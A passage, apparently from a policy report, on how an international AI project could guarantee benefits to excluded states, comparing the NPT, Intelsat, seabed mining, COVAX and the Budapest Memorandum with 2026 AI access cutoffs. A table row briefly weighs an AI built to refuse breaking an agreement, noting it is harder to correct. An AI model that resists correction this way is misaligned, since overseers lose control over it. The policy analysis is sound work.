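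| Equity issued in advance | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Up to the host state | Low |
| Payments based on revenue | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Very low |
| Control of chip-making equipment | Strong | Moderate until the project can replace it | None | Moderate, because the supplier could equip a rival |
| Paused national programme | Strong | Weaker each year | Very weak | High, because racing can resume |
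| Data centres on the recipient's soil | Strong for small payments | Moderate | Weak | Moderate to high, because the recipient could train models on seized chips |
| Kill switch shared with excluded states | Strong | Strong if every data centre has one | Uncertain | Low, though a shutdown could interrupt useful work |
| Small reversible steps | Strong | Weak | None | High, because each side stays ready to race |
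| Independent panel | Moderate | Weak without escrow | None | Very low |
| Ratified treaty | Moderate | Weak | None | Very low |
| Pre-agreed penalties | Moderate | Weak | None | Low |
| Recipients' vote on benefits | Moderate | Weak | None | Very low |
| AI that refuses to break the agreement | Weak with current models | Uncertain | Possibly strong | Moderate to high, because the AI is harder to correct |

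The measures that would most reassure China tend to undermine the safety case for consolidation. If China's paused programme could catch up within a year, the project couldn't safely stop for two years to work on misalignment. China's stored models would also give thieves another target. If China kept its programme up to date so that its threat to restart stayed credible, the world would again have two frontier programmes, even though one was officially paused.

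A shared kill switch avoids most of this problem, because it lets outsiders stop the project without helping them build a rival. It could also improve safety, since more governments could shut down a dangerous system. If engineers could design a switch that the United States couldn't secretly bypass, China would probably do better to ask for that than for the right to keep a programme in reserve.

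## What earlier international bargains delivered

No AI project has tested these devices, but states have often promised each other a share of something valuable in return for restraint or cooperation. Five such bargains are useful comparisons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the satellite consortium Intelsat, the rules on deep-seabed mining, the COVAX vaccine scheme, and the Budapest Memorandum on Ukraine's nuclear weapons. The comparison covers what the weaker states gave up, what the stronger ones promised, how much of it arrived, and why. Five hand-picked cases can show how promises hold or fail in practice, but they can't establish a general rule, especially since some of them are famous because they went wrong.

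### Civilian nuclear help in return for no weapons

The United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology well before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in 1953, and Hymans (2011) traces how the idea entered the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and later the treaty.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology, but they offered other states little in return. Stafford and Trager describe how other governments objected to a permanent division between states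 with nuclear weapons and states without them. American intelligence had judged several of these states capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures and revised the text. Article IV of the final version commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no quantity, price or deadline, which makes it very hard to breach. Some scholars deny that it was offered in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States was not committed to helping the states that gave up weapons, and points out that it also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to getting other governments to sign. Both could be right, because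 a recipient may see a benefit as what it is owed in a trade while the giver sees it as a policy it can change.

Most of the nuclear technology that countries received came through ordinary trade. About 30 countries now run nuclear power stations, and many of them bought their first reactors abroad. Direct aid is much smaller. The IAEA's main technical cooperation fund, which relies on voluntary contributions, has a target of roughly €90 million a year and supports about 150 countries. That is around €600,000 per country, about a thousandth of what Kenya would receive under Forethought's formula.

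Suppliers also narrowed the promise over time. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers responded by coordinating their export rules. They were most cautious about enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In 2004, President George W. Bush asked suppliers to stop selling this technology to any state that didn't already have it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that the suppliers couldn't agree, so the Obama administration tried to get similar limits into its agreements with individual countries.

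These efforts were hard to reconcile with the treaty members' 2000 statement, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000), that countries should respect each other's choices about the fuel cycle. In 2008, the suppliers further weakened the link between restraint and reward by allowing civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty and did not give up its weapons.

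Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but they never received any. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals or release natural gas. *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024) explains that countries without nuclear weapons feared missing out and insisted on guaranteed access to the benefits. The nuclear powers would have kept control of the devices and set them off on other countries' behalf, without charging for the research behind them. This was a little like API access, because the recipients would have got the results without the dangerous technology.

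No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion service under Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American programme to develop such explosions ended in 1975, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. Gilinsky quotes William Burr of the National Security Archive, who calls Article V "virtually a dead letter" because the US government treated all nuclear explosives as weapons. In 2000, the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit peaceful explosions too.

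Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. These states lost little when the promise went unfulfilled, because blasting canals with nuclear explosives was a bad idea. But the nuclear powers were able to escape the obligation without repealing Article V, by deciding that the benefit was too dangerous to provide. An AI project could do the same with each new model, and it might often be right about the danger.

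### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help encouraged restraint or made weapons easier to build. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build weapons successfully, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Other researchers found a similar link for IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, call the IAEA the most widely available source of assistance.

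These results don't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, since a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Stafford and Trager also note that in Fuhrmann's study, joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty commitment may therefore have discouraged weapons programmes while the help given in return encouraged them.

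Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the comparison reverses, to 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for those without. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller found no clear link in either direction.

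These findings rest on very few events. The 0.17 percent represents one country and the 0.51 percent about four, so moving one country between groups can change the result. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power and shows that dropping Iran from the data removes most of the evidence for a link.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Fuhrmann includes research reactors and training, while Miller leaves them out. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, and a bomb programme needs trained physicists more than it needs a power station. The AI equivalents of research reactors and trained physicists would be compute and engineers, not API access.

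Miller also suggests that power stations might encourage restraint because they attract foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and because a country that needs foreign fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Hymans argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. If Miller is right, the dependence that makes API access unattractive to Kenya would also make Kenya's restraint more reliable.

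The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at its main aim, limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in that number within a decade. Today there are nine, although Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 states could build the weapons. Help with civilian nuclear technology can explain only part of this restraint, since many of these states also had American protection.

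Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gain security from one another, which the nuclear powers don't have to supply, because each is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. States outside an AI project would gain less from one another's restraint. Kenya, for example, has little reason to fear that Tanzania will build a superintelligence, and the project itself would continue to develop AI.

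The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, but they have been slow to deliver it. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 38,000 when the treaty took effect to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell to around 12,000. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the treaty's latest review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. CNAS, an American security think tank, expects the bargain to come under further strain and thinks the United States is losing its ability to use civilian nuclear sales as leverage. Even so, by 2025 only North Korea had announced that it was leaving the treaty.

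### Intelsat and the falling American share

Intelsat is the most encouraging of the five cases, because the United States gave up formal control on roughly the terms it had promised. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the history behind the proposal named after Intelsat. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 to build a single global system of communications satellites. Members gave up the right to set up competing regional systems in exchange for satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the inventions and technical data.

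Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the satellite system. The formula counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, so American calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the interim terms, because later members could hold only 17 percent in total. More than 60 countries had joined by 1969, so a typical latecomer had well under half a percent of the votes.

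The United States still couldn't make major decisions alone. It needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over at least some European members. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement on budgets, contracts and some other matters fell to 8.5 percent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

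| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Definitive terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |
| One country, one vote | No | Yes, in one of three governing bodies |

By the early 1980s, the American share had fallen to about a quarter as other countries used the system more.

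The United States accepted this partly because it wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, would build a system for rich countries only. It agreed to generous terms later in exchange for favourable terms immediately. All parties expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and build ground stations.

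Washington also kept the influence it cared about most. The most important choice was the type of satellite, and Washington got the high-orbit design it wanted while it still had a majority. By the time its share fell, reversing that choice would have made little sense. An AI project with similar interim terms might also decide to deploy a superintelligence before outsiders gained any real say.

Poor countries did well out of Intelsat, even though the United States had kept them out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand equal votes. The United States also wanted to win them over in the Cold War. Intelsat's satellites reached every inhabited continent by 1969, and Kenya opened a ground station at Longonot in 1970. The annual charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 in the early 1980s. Intelsat charged everyone the same price,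 so competition on the busy routes between rich countries also lowered prices for countries with no alternative.

Intelsat membership was open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union, and staying outside didn't mean losing all access. The Soviet Union never joined and set up a small rival, Intersputnik, but from 1978 an Intelsat circuit carried part of the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Forethought's draft would be much harsher, because a state in bad standing would lose all AI-related trade.

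The bargain was less favorable to potential competitors. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellites, Symphonie, they had to ask the United States to launch them. The United States agreed only on the condition that the satellites not be used commercially. Europe then developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A Dutch or Japanese government that lost access to frontier models might likewise develop its own, if it still had the chips.

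Support for Intelsat faded along with its original purpose. Domestic satellites, regional systems and undersea cables took away customers, the Cold War ended, and the members privatised it in 2001. Kenya had benefited for decades from two superpowers competing for its loyalty. A consolidated AI project would aim to have no competitor, so it would have less need to win over outside states.

### Deep-seabed mining and the revenue that never came

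In the 1960s, mining companies became interested in metal-rich rocks on the Pacific floor. The United Nations declared in 1970 that the seabed beyond national control was the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this idea into detailed rules, under which an International Seabed Authority would issue licences, collect payments and distribute the proceeds, with particular regard for developing countries.

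A mining company could choose to pay 5 percent of the value of the metal it produced in the first ten years and 12 percent after that, plus fixed fees. It also had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, so that the Authority could reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise couldn't buy the equipment it needed on the open market, licensed companies had to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms. Member states would also finance the first Enterprise mine.

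The payments would have been modest. A mine with $1 billion in annual sales would have paid $50 million a year at first, or about $400,000 for each of 125 developing countries. The provisions for technology and a mine were more ambitious, because they would have turned poor countries into producers.

This was part of a larger deal. Coastal states accepted free passage for foreign ships and aircraft through important straits, which mattered greatly to the American and Soviet navies. President Reagan refused to sign the treaty in 1982 because of the seabed rules. The following year, he announced that the United States would treat the navigation rules as existing international law. The United States therefore claimed the navigation rights without accepting the seabed rules, and the other parties had no practical way to withhold those rights.

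By late 1993, 60 states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries, and none could finance a seabed mine. Rather than run an authority with no miners and little money, they accepted a new agreement in July 1994. It made these changes:

- The compulsory technology-transfer rules no longer applied.
- Member states no longer had to finance an Enterprise mine.
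- The detailed payment terms gave way to general principles for the Authority to work out later.
- The country with the largest economy in 1994, which was the United States, was entitled to a seat on the Authority's council if it joined.

The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The US Senate never approved it, so poor countries made the concessions without getting the member they most wanted.

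By 2025, the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, and its members had not agreed on how to divide any revenue. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for areas that the convention places under the Authority. The United States had the companies and ships to do the mining. It had never joined the convention or accepted the Authority's right to charge those companies, so it wasn't breaking a treaty promise.

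Intelsat and the seabed regime both revised their terms after about a decade. Outsiders gained from Intelsat's revision because the United States had committed to renegotiate and needed a working network in other countries. The seabed rules were weakened because developing countries needed miners who didn't need them. They were also easier to weaken because, in 1994, seabed mining had produced no income for finance ministries to rely on, and no company relied on the transferred technology. Forethought's reserved equity would be similarly easy to reduce before the project paid its first dividend.

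### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

COVAX was a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly and share them between rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI set it up in 2020. Richer participants would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of each country's population.

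COVAX was a test of generosity more than of trade, because poor countries gave up very little in return, though they may have looked less urgently for other suppliers.

COVAX, the global scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It had delivered just over 900 million by then, about 45 percent of its target, mostly in the last three months of the year. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by that point, compared with roughly three-quarters in high-income countries. The scheme had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original deadline.

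Rich countries secured early access to COVID-19 vaccines by signing contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money. By November 2020, high-income countries with 14 percent of the world's people had reserved just over half of all the doses manufacturers had promised. Many of these countries also joined COVAX, which let them support fair sharing in public while competing with COVAX for supplies.

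A contract didn't guarantee delivery. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and Gavi and the Gates Foundation had put up $300 million in advance to expand production there. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back most exports to vaccinate its own people. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, estimated that COVAX would be 190 million doses short by the end of June. Kenya had received about 1 million of the 3.6 million doses in its first allocation, and many Kenyans who had received one dose had to wait for the second.

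It is hard to blame the Indian government for stopping vaccine exports. Its own citizens were dying and would hold it responsible at the next election, while Kenyans had no vote there. Stopping exports was also easy because the factory was in India. The United States and Europe also restricted exports of vaccines or their ingredients, and had less excuse once they had more doses than they could use.

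In May 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed a $50 billion plan to end the pandemic faster, and estimated that it would add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025. Rich countries were still slow to share vaccines, even though sharing would have been cheap and they would have received much of the gain. This case weighs against the argument that a very rich AI project would be generous because generosity would cost it little.

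One explanation is that vaccine doses, not money, were scarce in early 2021, and frightened voters elsewhere wanted the same doses that Kenya needed. Once rich countries had a surplus, they gave a lot away, often too late to be useful. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire.

An AI project could also run short of compute even if it had plenty of money. If its members wanted every available chip for defence or medical research during a crisis, they would probably cut foreign access first, even if Kenya had paid in advance. The project might restore access later, when its chips were idle and its models were out of date.

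### Ukraine's weapons and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and even more shorter-range ones on its territory. Moscow kept the codes needed to use the long-range weapons, so Ukraine had the weapons but no working deterrent. It might have gained full control within a year or two, but maintaining the warheads would have been expensive, and Washington and Moscow were pressing it to give them up.

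Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia and join the NPT. The United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to control it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like the one NATO members have.

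Ukraine also got more concrete benefits under a separate deal in January 1994. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. The warheads and the fuel moved in stages, so either side could stop if the other did. This part of the bargain worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

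Russia broke the assurances it gave Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in March 2014, but Russia's foreign minister declined to attend. The signatories had also agreed to go to the UN Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but Russia has a veto there. The United States and Britain later sent weapons and money, which the memorandum did not require.

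Russia thus broke the promises and was also one of the judges of whether they had been broken. The United States could be in the same position under Forethought's rules on good standing. Ukraine had given up its leverage within 18 months in return for promises that had to last forever. Those promises seemed to hold for almost 20 years, although Russia cut off gas supplies during disputes in 2006 and 2009. A state assessing the memorandum in 2005 might reasonably have called it a success.

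It is unclear how much Ukraine lost, because nobody knows whether it could have kept the weapons or whether Russia would have attacked in the 1990s to prevent that. But any Chinese official who considers closing a frontier AI programme in return for a promise of non-interference will know the case. China would give up more than Ukraine did, since its AI programme already works, though it would keep its nuclear weapons.

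### Where the promises held and where they failed

| Bargain | What weaker states gave up | What they were offered | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Civilian technology, disarmament | A lot of trade, little aid, partial disarmament |
| Intelsat | Competing satellite systems | Service, technical data, better terms later | All of these |
| Seabed mining | Control over straits, as part of a wider deal | Revenue, technology, a mine of their own | No revenue and no mine by 2025 |
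| COVAX | Very little | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | About 900 million by then |
| Budapest | Warheads on Ukrainian soil | Fuel and aid, respect for borders | The fuel and aid, and peace until 2014 |

The clearest contrast is within the Budapest bargain, where the same countries promised Ukraine both fuel and respect for its borders. The fuel arrived because Ukraine could stop sending warheads, and the promise about borders was broken after Ukraine had none left to send. This is a simple case of the commitment problem, and it supports exchanging concessions for benefits in small steps, but only when one side can finish delivering the benefits before the other has given up all its leverage.

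The Intelsat bargain lasted for a related reason. The United States needed foreign ground stations every day, and a member that felt cheated could eventually take its traffic elsewhere. In 2021, India needed nothing from Kenya as urgently as it needed to supply its own hospitals. Seabed miners needed even less from the countries that were meant to receive their royalties.

Control of the physical source seems to have mattered more than the wording of the agreement. COVAX had signed contracts and paid in advance, but the vaccines were in factories it didn't control. Poor countries have got more out of Article IV of the NPT, which is short and vague, than out of the seabed rules, which ran to many pages. Precise terms can still help, as when the requirement to renegotiate Intelsat's terms gave the Europeans something definite to insist on, but that worked because they also had some bargaining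 power.

These outcomes may have other explanations. Intelsat may have succeeded mainly because satellite telephone calls weren't worth fighting over, and COVAX may have failed mainly because it had only a year to prepare. The seabed regime might have paid out if metal prices had been higher. Five cases are too few to separate at least as many plausible causes. A different selection could also make international agreements look more successful, since hundreds of them on post, aviation and river water have worked for decades without attracting much attention.

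### Where AI differs

AI could be worse for outsiders than any of these technologies because the leader's advantage may keep growing. A basic 1960s nuclear weapon would still deter an invasion today, so a country that fell behind the superpowers could be fairly safe with a modest arsenal. Two-year-old AI may offer no such protection against a rapidly improving project. In 1964, the United States traded away influence it expected to lose anyway. Forethought recognises that Washington may be less willing to do this for AI if it expects its dominance to increase.

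The Netherlands is in a better position than European governments were in 1964, when they considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they didn't have the technology. The United States could have built Intelsat's satellites without foreign parts, but it can't currently make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines. The Dutch could therefore ask for more than the Europeans got, such as a fixed date for better terms and a vote that the founders can't dilute.

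AI's military importance makes sharing harder too. Armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat could share technical data about civilian ones, although American export controls still caused problems. Inspectors can also check whether fuel is missing from a nuclear power station, but they have no equivalent check for a general AI model, which can both write software for a hospital and look for weaknesses in a power grid. However, the potential gains from AI are much larger than those from satellites, and Forethought suggests that this could make it easier to agree on how to divide them.

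The most important difference for a country such as Kenya may be how quickly a benefit can be withdrawn. An AI provider can end API access in seconds. A vaccine can't be taken back once it has been given, and a country keeps its ground station even if the satellite operator turns hostile. A nuclear power station can usually run for a year or more before it needs new fuel.

In 1963, the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that banned such exports unless the buyer opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and American deliveries stopped within a few years. The reactors kept running, which gave India time to find another supplier, and France agreed to provide the fuel in 1982. A country cut off by a consolidated AI project would have no other supplier of the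 best models.

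## How states get and lose access to foreign AI today

India had several years to replace its American reactor fuel, but in June 2026 foreign users of two leading AI models lost access on the same day the US government ordered the cutoff. No treaty promised those users anything, so the episode can't show whether a project would keep a binding guarantee. It does show how the United States and its AI companies treat foreigners they owe nothing, and a guarantee would have to improve on that.

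### Countries that can't buy access

American AI companies decide which countries to serve. Dennis and colleagues recorded the exclusions in January 2025, and OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* gives a more recent list for its API.

| Supplier and date | UN members without access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |
| OpenAI's API, mid-2026 | The same seven and Cuba |
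| Google's Gemini, January 2025 | Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, and Myanmar for the API only |
| Anthropic's Claude, January 2025 | Belarus, China, Iran, Libya, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |

OpenAI's list hardly changed in 18 months, and the earlier count may just have missed Cuba. The eight countries without access have about a fifth of the world's people, most of them in China. Kenya and the Netherlands have access.

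The companies serve different sets of countries. In January 2025, a programmer in Libya could use OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. A consolidated project would have only one list of supported countries.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also bars any organisation more than 50 percent owned by companies based in places such as China, wherever it operates. A Chinese-owned firm in Nairobi therefore can't use Claude, even though a Kenyan-owned firm there can. One of Anthropic's reasons is that such firms could distil its models and compete with American companies. Excluding them serves both security and commercial interests, and a project would have the same two motives for deciding that China was not in good standing.

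### Chips, and the customers of chip buyers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules keep changing. In April 2025, it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August, it had agreed to allow them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

The rules for other countries have also been unstable. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a three-tier system. The Netherlands was among 18 close partners that could buy chips fairly freely, Kenya was in a large middle group with limits, and China was in the bottom tier. The Trump administration scrapped the system in May, two days before most of it was due to take effect. Kenya benefited from the repeal but had no more say in it than in the original rule.

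Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. The Business Times quoted insiders as saying that Moonshot's releases would slow if the company lost this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

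The licence rule also affects third countries. A data centre in Kenya that rented a lot of computing power to Moonshot would need American permission for its own chips. Under a consolidated project, a state's good standing could likewise depend on its trading partners as well as its own restraint.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The US order of 12 June is the closest thing yet to a test of conditional access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. The order exempted no allies and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Four of those six countries would be founders of Forethought's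 project.

Nobody had accused these countries of doing anything wrong. According to Anthropic, the government didn't specify its concern in the letter, but seemed to believe that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told it. Either way, foreign users lost access because of a suspected fault in the product, and a state that met every condition of good standing could be cut off for the same reason.

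American organisations got access back first. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms after two weeks. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

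Under the new arrangement, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. So a Kenyan hospital's access now depends partly on whether an American company keeps its promises to the American government, which Kenya can't influence and would struggle to check.

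The ban lasted only 18 days, but Anthropic faced competition that a consolidated project would not. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic badly wanted them back. Its other models stayed available, but customers could also switch to OpenAI, so Anthropic would have lost business in a long ban. Even in June, OpenAI was not a fully independent alternative, because it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

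A short interruption is also hard to deter. The Dutch government would have looked absurd if it had stopped ASML's exports over an 18-day outage, even though 18 days is a long time for a clinic that relies on a model to read its scans. The Netherlands' leverage is better suited to preventing a permanent breach than to preventing short outages.

The next ban might be easier for the US government to sustain. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies had such controls, the government could cut off foreigners while Americans kept their access, and American voters and businesses would complain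 less.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. In Britain, Key (2026) asked in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU's attempts to get Mythos are an example of a friendly government seeking access to a restricted model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave access to about 50 partners. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) compares those abilities to an advanced security researcher's. The European Commission wanted access for European companies and planned to send officials to San Francisco to ask for it, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which adds that US officials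 had recently blocked wider distribution.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic chose organisations whose software, if hacked, could put huge numbers of people at risk. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce defensive tool, but it favours countries whose companies write widely used software. Kenya might benefit from the resulting patches without getting access to the model.

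Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos. The American order came eleven days later. An EU spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)), three months after selected partners had received the model (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

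Some of this delay may have been ordinary negotiation over security. Still, it took about five months from the first announcement for one EU agency to get a model to test, even though the EU has 450 million people and a market that Anthropic wants to sell to. Competition from OpenAI, which had already given ENISA its latest models, may have helped. A state with less to offer, asking a project with no competitors, should expect a longer wait.

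### Programmes that offer access

Governments also offer AI to countries they want as partners, but the sums are small. In 2024, the Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Forethought's formula would give Kenya alone six times as much every year. President Trump took office a few months later, and by July 2025 his administration had closed USAID, the main American aid agency. It is unclear how much of the $100 million was paid.

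Trump's programme, which began with an executive order in July 2025, promotes exports instead of aid. American companies put together packages of chips, models and software, and federal agencies can help finance the sale. This might suit the Netherlands or a Gulf state, but a government that couldn't afford American AI before would still need to raise or borrow the money.

China presents its offer as cooperation between developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative includes help with infrastructure and access to Chinese AI products. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. The proposal didn't specify how much a country such as Kenya would receive, but it has appeal because Kenya could take part without the US government's approval.

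UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund for AI with a target of $3 billion, but the UN can't make anyone contribute. If 130 developing countries shared that amount equally, each would get a one-time payment of about $23 million, which would pay for some useful training and a modest amount of computing.

Wiaterek and Snoeij see benefit-sharing as another form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid. They note that middle powers matter less as AI suppliers than as aid donors, so recipients have fewer alternatives to the United States and China. They suggest that a country with a big market could bargain for better terms. India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could for example ask for help building AI locally as well as for access to the best models. This bargaining power depends on having competing suppliers.

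### Models that nobody outside can use

Forethought's draft lets the project choose which models to sell, so keeping the best one for itself would break no promise.

AI companies already use some models only internally. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic has no current plans to release it. This is weak evidence of hoarding, because Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and Model 2 improved on Mythos by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6. By November, Anthropic had released a better public model, Fable 5.2.

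A more serious sign came that month, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to the article, which drew on more than two dozen sources. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

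If these employees are right, the gap between a developer's internal models and the models it sells could become much larger than the gap between American and Chinese models. An internal model can also help build its successor, so the gap might keep growing. China would then learn little about the project's actual capabilities from testing the models on sale.

A treaty could tie access to internal use, for example by requiring the project to offer a model no more than 12 months behind the best one its staff used. But inspectors would have to see the internal models, and the rule might force the project to release something dangerous. It would be safer to let the project withhold a model if it paid compensation that rose with the length of the delay. This would also make it harder to repeat what happened to the promise of peaceful nuclear explosions.

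### Free models as an alternative

An excluded state needs the project less if it can download a good model for free. Suppose the project's model is worth $100 a year to a Kenyan clinic and the best open-weight model is worth $80. The clinic would pay at most $20 a year for access to the project's model, and would lose only $20 a year if the project cut it off.

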